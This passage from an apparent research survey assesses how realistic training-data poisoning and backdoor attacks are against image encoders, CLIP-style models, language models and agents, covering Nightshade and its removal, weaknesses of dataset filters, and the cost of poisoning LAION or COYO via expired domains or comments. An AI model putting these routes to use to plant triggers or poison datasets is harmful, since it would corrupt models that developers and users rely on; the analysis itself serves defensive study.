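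The nearest known example seems to have been an accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that a picture of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions acted as a backdoor trigger. The researchers recovered the trigger from their own CLIP model and from a public one trained on a larger dataset of the same type. So a web dataset can put a backdoor into a released model without the model's developers noticing. Both models were trained on images with captions, and there is no comparable finding for an encoder trained on images alone.

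### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists openly perturb their own pictures before posting them, using Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the same developers that target text-to-image models. Glaze makes it harder for a model to copy an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage what the model learns. A person can still see that a picture treated with Nightshade matches its caption, but *GLEAN* (2024) explains that its features in the model are very different from those the caption suggests. A picture of a dog, for instance, might have features like a cat's. Nightshade perturbs the input and leaves the label correct, much like the adversarial poisoning that Tao and colleagues tested.

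TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports more than 8.8 million downloads of the two tools, but this doesn't show how many treated pictures are online or in training sets. Nightshade doesn't need a large share of a dataset, because it attacks one concept at a time and only other pictures of that concept weaken the poison's effect. Still, *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tunes a model on 10,000 images, and a test of that size can't show what happens in pretraining on hundreds of millions.

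A developer can remove the perturbations in several ways. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) added random noise to treated pictures, then enlarged them with an image generator. This removed Glaze's visible changes, and Glaze 2.0 protected pictures no better. Glaze's developers then released version 2.1, which they said was more resistant, and pointed out that such cleaning lowers picture quality.

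A later method, *LightShed*, detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. Nightshade is public, so it can be used to make as many treated pictures as needed to train a network to recognise the changes. The network estimates the perturbation in a picture and subtracts it. This approach may not work on a private tool whose output the defender has never seen.

Ordinary image processing does not always remove perturbations completely. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LightShed can still reconstruct them after moderate editing of the picture. Enough of the pattern must therefore survive for a detector to find it, although it might be too weak to mislead a model.

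How much of a perturbation survives resizing depends on its pattern. Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each block of 16 pixels. If the perturbation randomly raises or lowers each pixel by about 8 brightness levels, independently of the others, the typical change after averaging is only 2 levels. A smooth pattern that shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction keeps nearly all its strength. Compression also tends to remove fine detail first. An attacker can prepare for such steps, as He and colleagues did for cropping and colour changes. But most of the attacks on encoders described earlier have been tested only on research datasets, without the repeated resizing and compression that web images go through.

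Neither tool was designed to attack encoders trained without captions, and nobody appears to have tested whether they harm one.

### What replaces a person looking at each picture

People who label a dataset have to look at every image. They would probably miss a change of 8 levels out of 255, but they might well notice hundreds of Rottweilers with the same coloured square, or two unrelated pictures joined side by side. If the data isn't labelled, nobody has to look at it. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated datasets don't need to be hidden from annotators. Most experiments therefore limit visible changes more strictly than an attacker would need to when poisoning many web datasets.

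Common Crawl is too large to check by hand. It contains more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Its operators deliberately leave it uncurated (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets*, 2025), so developers rely on automatically filtered versions.

The simplest filter is a blocklist of websites. The developers of TildeOpen used one to exclude the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, but a blocklist works only for known sources. *SWARM* (2026) is a set of 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained annotators checked for Russian propaganda. Most of the documents that supported a propaganda claim came from sites that were not on the blocklist, because mainstream sites also carried such material. Likewise, only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media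 came from known government or news sites.

Quality filters remove badly written or repetitive pages. In the study of comments, 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of those with planted text, so the filters were only slightly more likely to remove a poisoned page.

Deduplication removes repeated items, which should weaken attacks that rely on many copies of one photograph or document. It is much less effective against a trigger placed on hundreds of different pictures. Removing duplicate pages made no difference to the planted comments, since each was on a different page. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in it, but removing duplicates across all crawls would leave only 58 million.

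Developers can remove outliers from image datasets, meaning pictures whose features are unlike those of their neighbours. In Conceptual Captions, this removed useless images, such as notices that a picture was no longer available, without making the CLIP model worse. But triggers like the ripple in CTRL give poisoned pictures features similar to those of normal ones. The clustering used for DINOv3, which favours variety, might help an attacker whose pictures formed an unusual group, though this seems to be untested.

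### Matching the attacks to real access

The table compares the amount of poison that worked in experiments with the access researchers have measured. The columns come from different datasets, so the comparison is approximate.

| Attack | Poison used in experiments | Measured access for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning | Half or more of the images for a clear effect | Expired domains hosted at most 1.51% of a large captioned dataset |
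| Patch backdoor, images only | 0.5% of the images | At least 0.10% of COYO-700M for $1,000 |
| Targeted error in a CLIP-style model | 1,000 of about 408 million images | About 41,000 of those images for $60 a year |
| Gibberish backdoor in a language model | 250 long documents | Comments could reach about 0.13% of crawled pages |
| Command backdoor in an agent | About 500,000 short documents | The same route, but with hundreds of millions of pages to try |

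An outsider who can poison one or two per cent of the data cannot ruin an encoder for all images. The owner of a closed collection, such as a hospital or a photo archive, can do so if the perturbations survive processing and the developer has no clean copies.

Captioned datasets are the most exposed to poisoning. Before the hashes were available, $60 would have bought control of about forty times as many images as the targeted attack on LAION-400M needed. The hashes block this attack for anyone who checks them, but three large datasets released after the first version of the study by Carlini and colleagues did not include them.

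Backdoors in encoders trained only on images are the hardest to judge. If an attacker needs to poison 0.5% of the data, that means about 3.7 million images in COYO-700M, or 8.4 million in the selection used for DINOv3. If a few hundred images are enough whatever the size of the dataset, almost anyone could supply them. The tests by Saha and colleagues can't settle this, because the DINOv3 selection has more than a thousand times as many images as the full ImageNet. Expired domains wouldn't help an attacker against DINOv3, whose main source was public Instagram posts. The attacker would have to post pictures there and hope that the automatic selection kept them.
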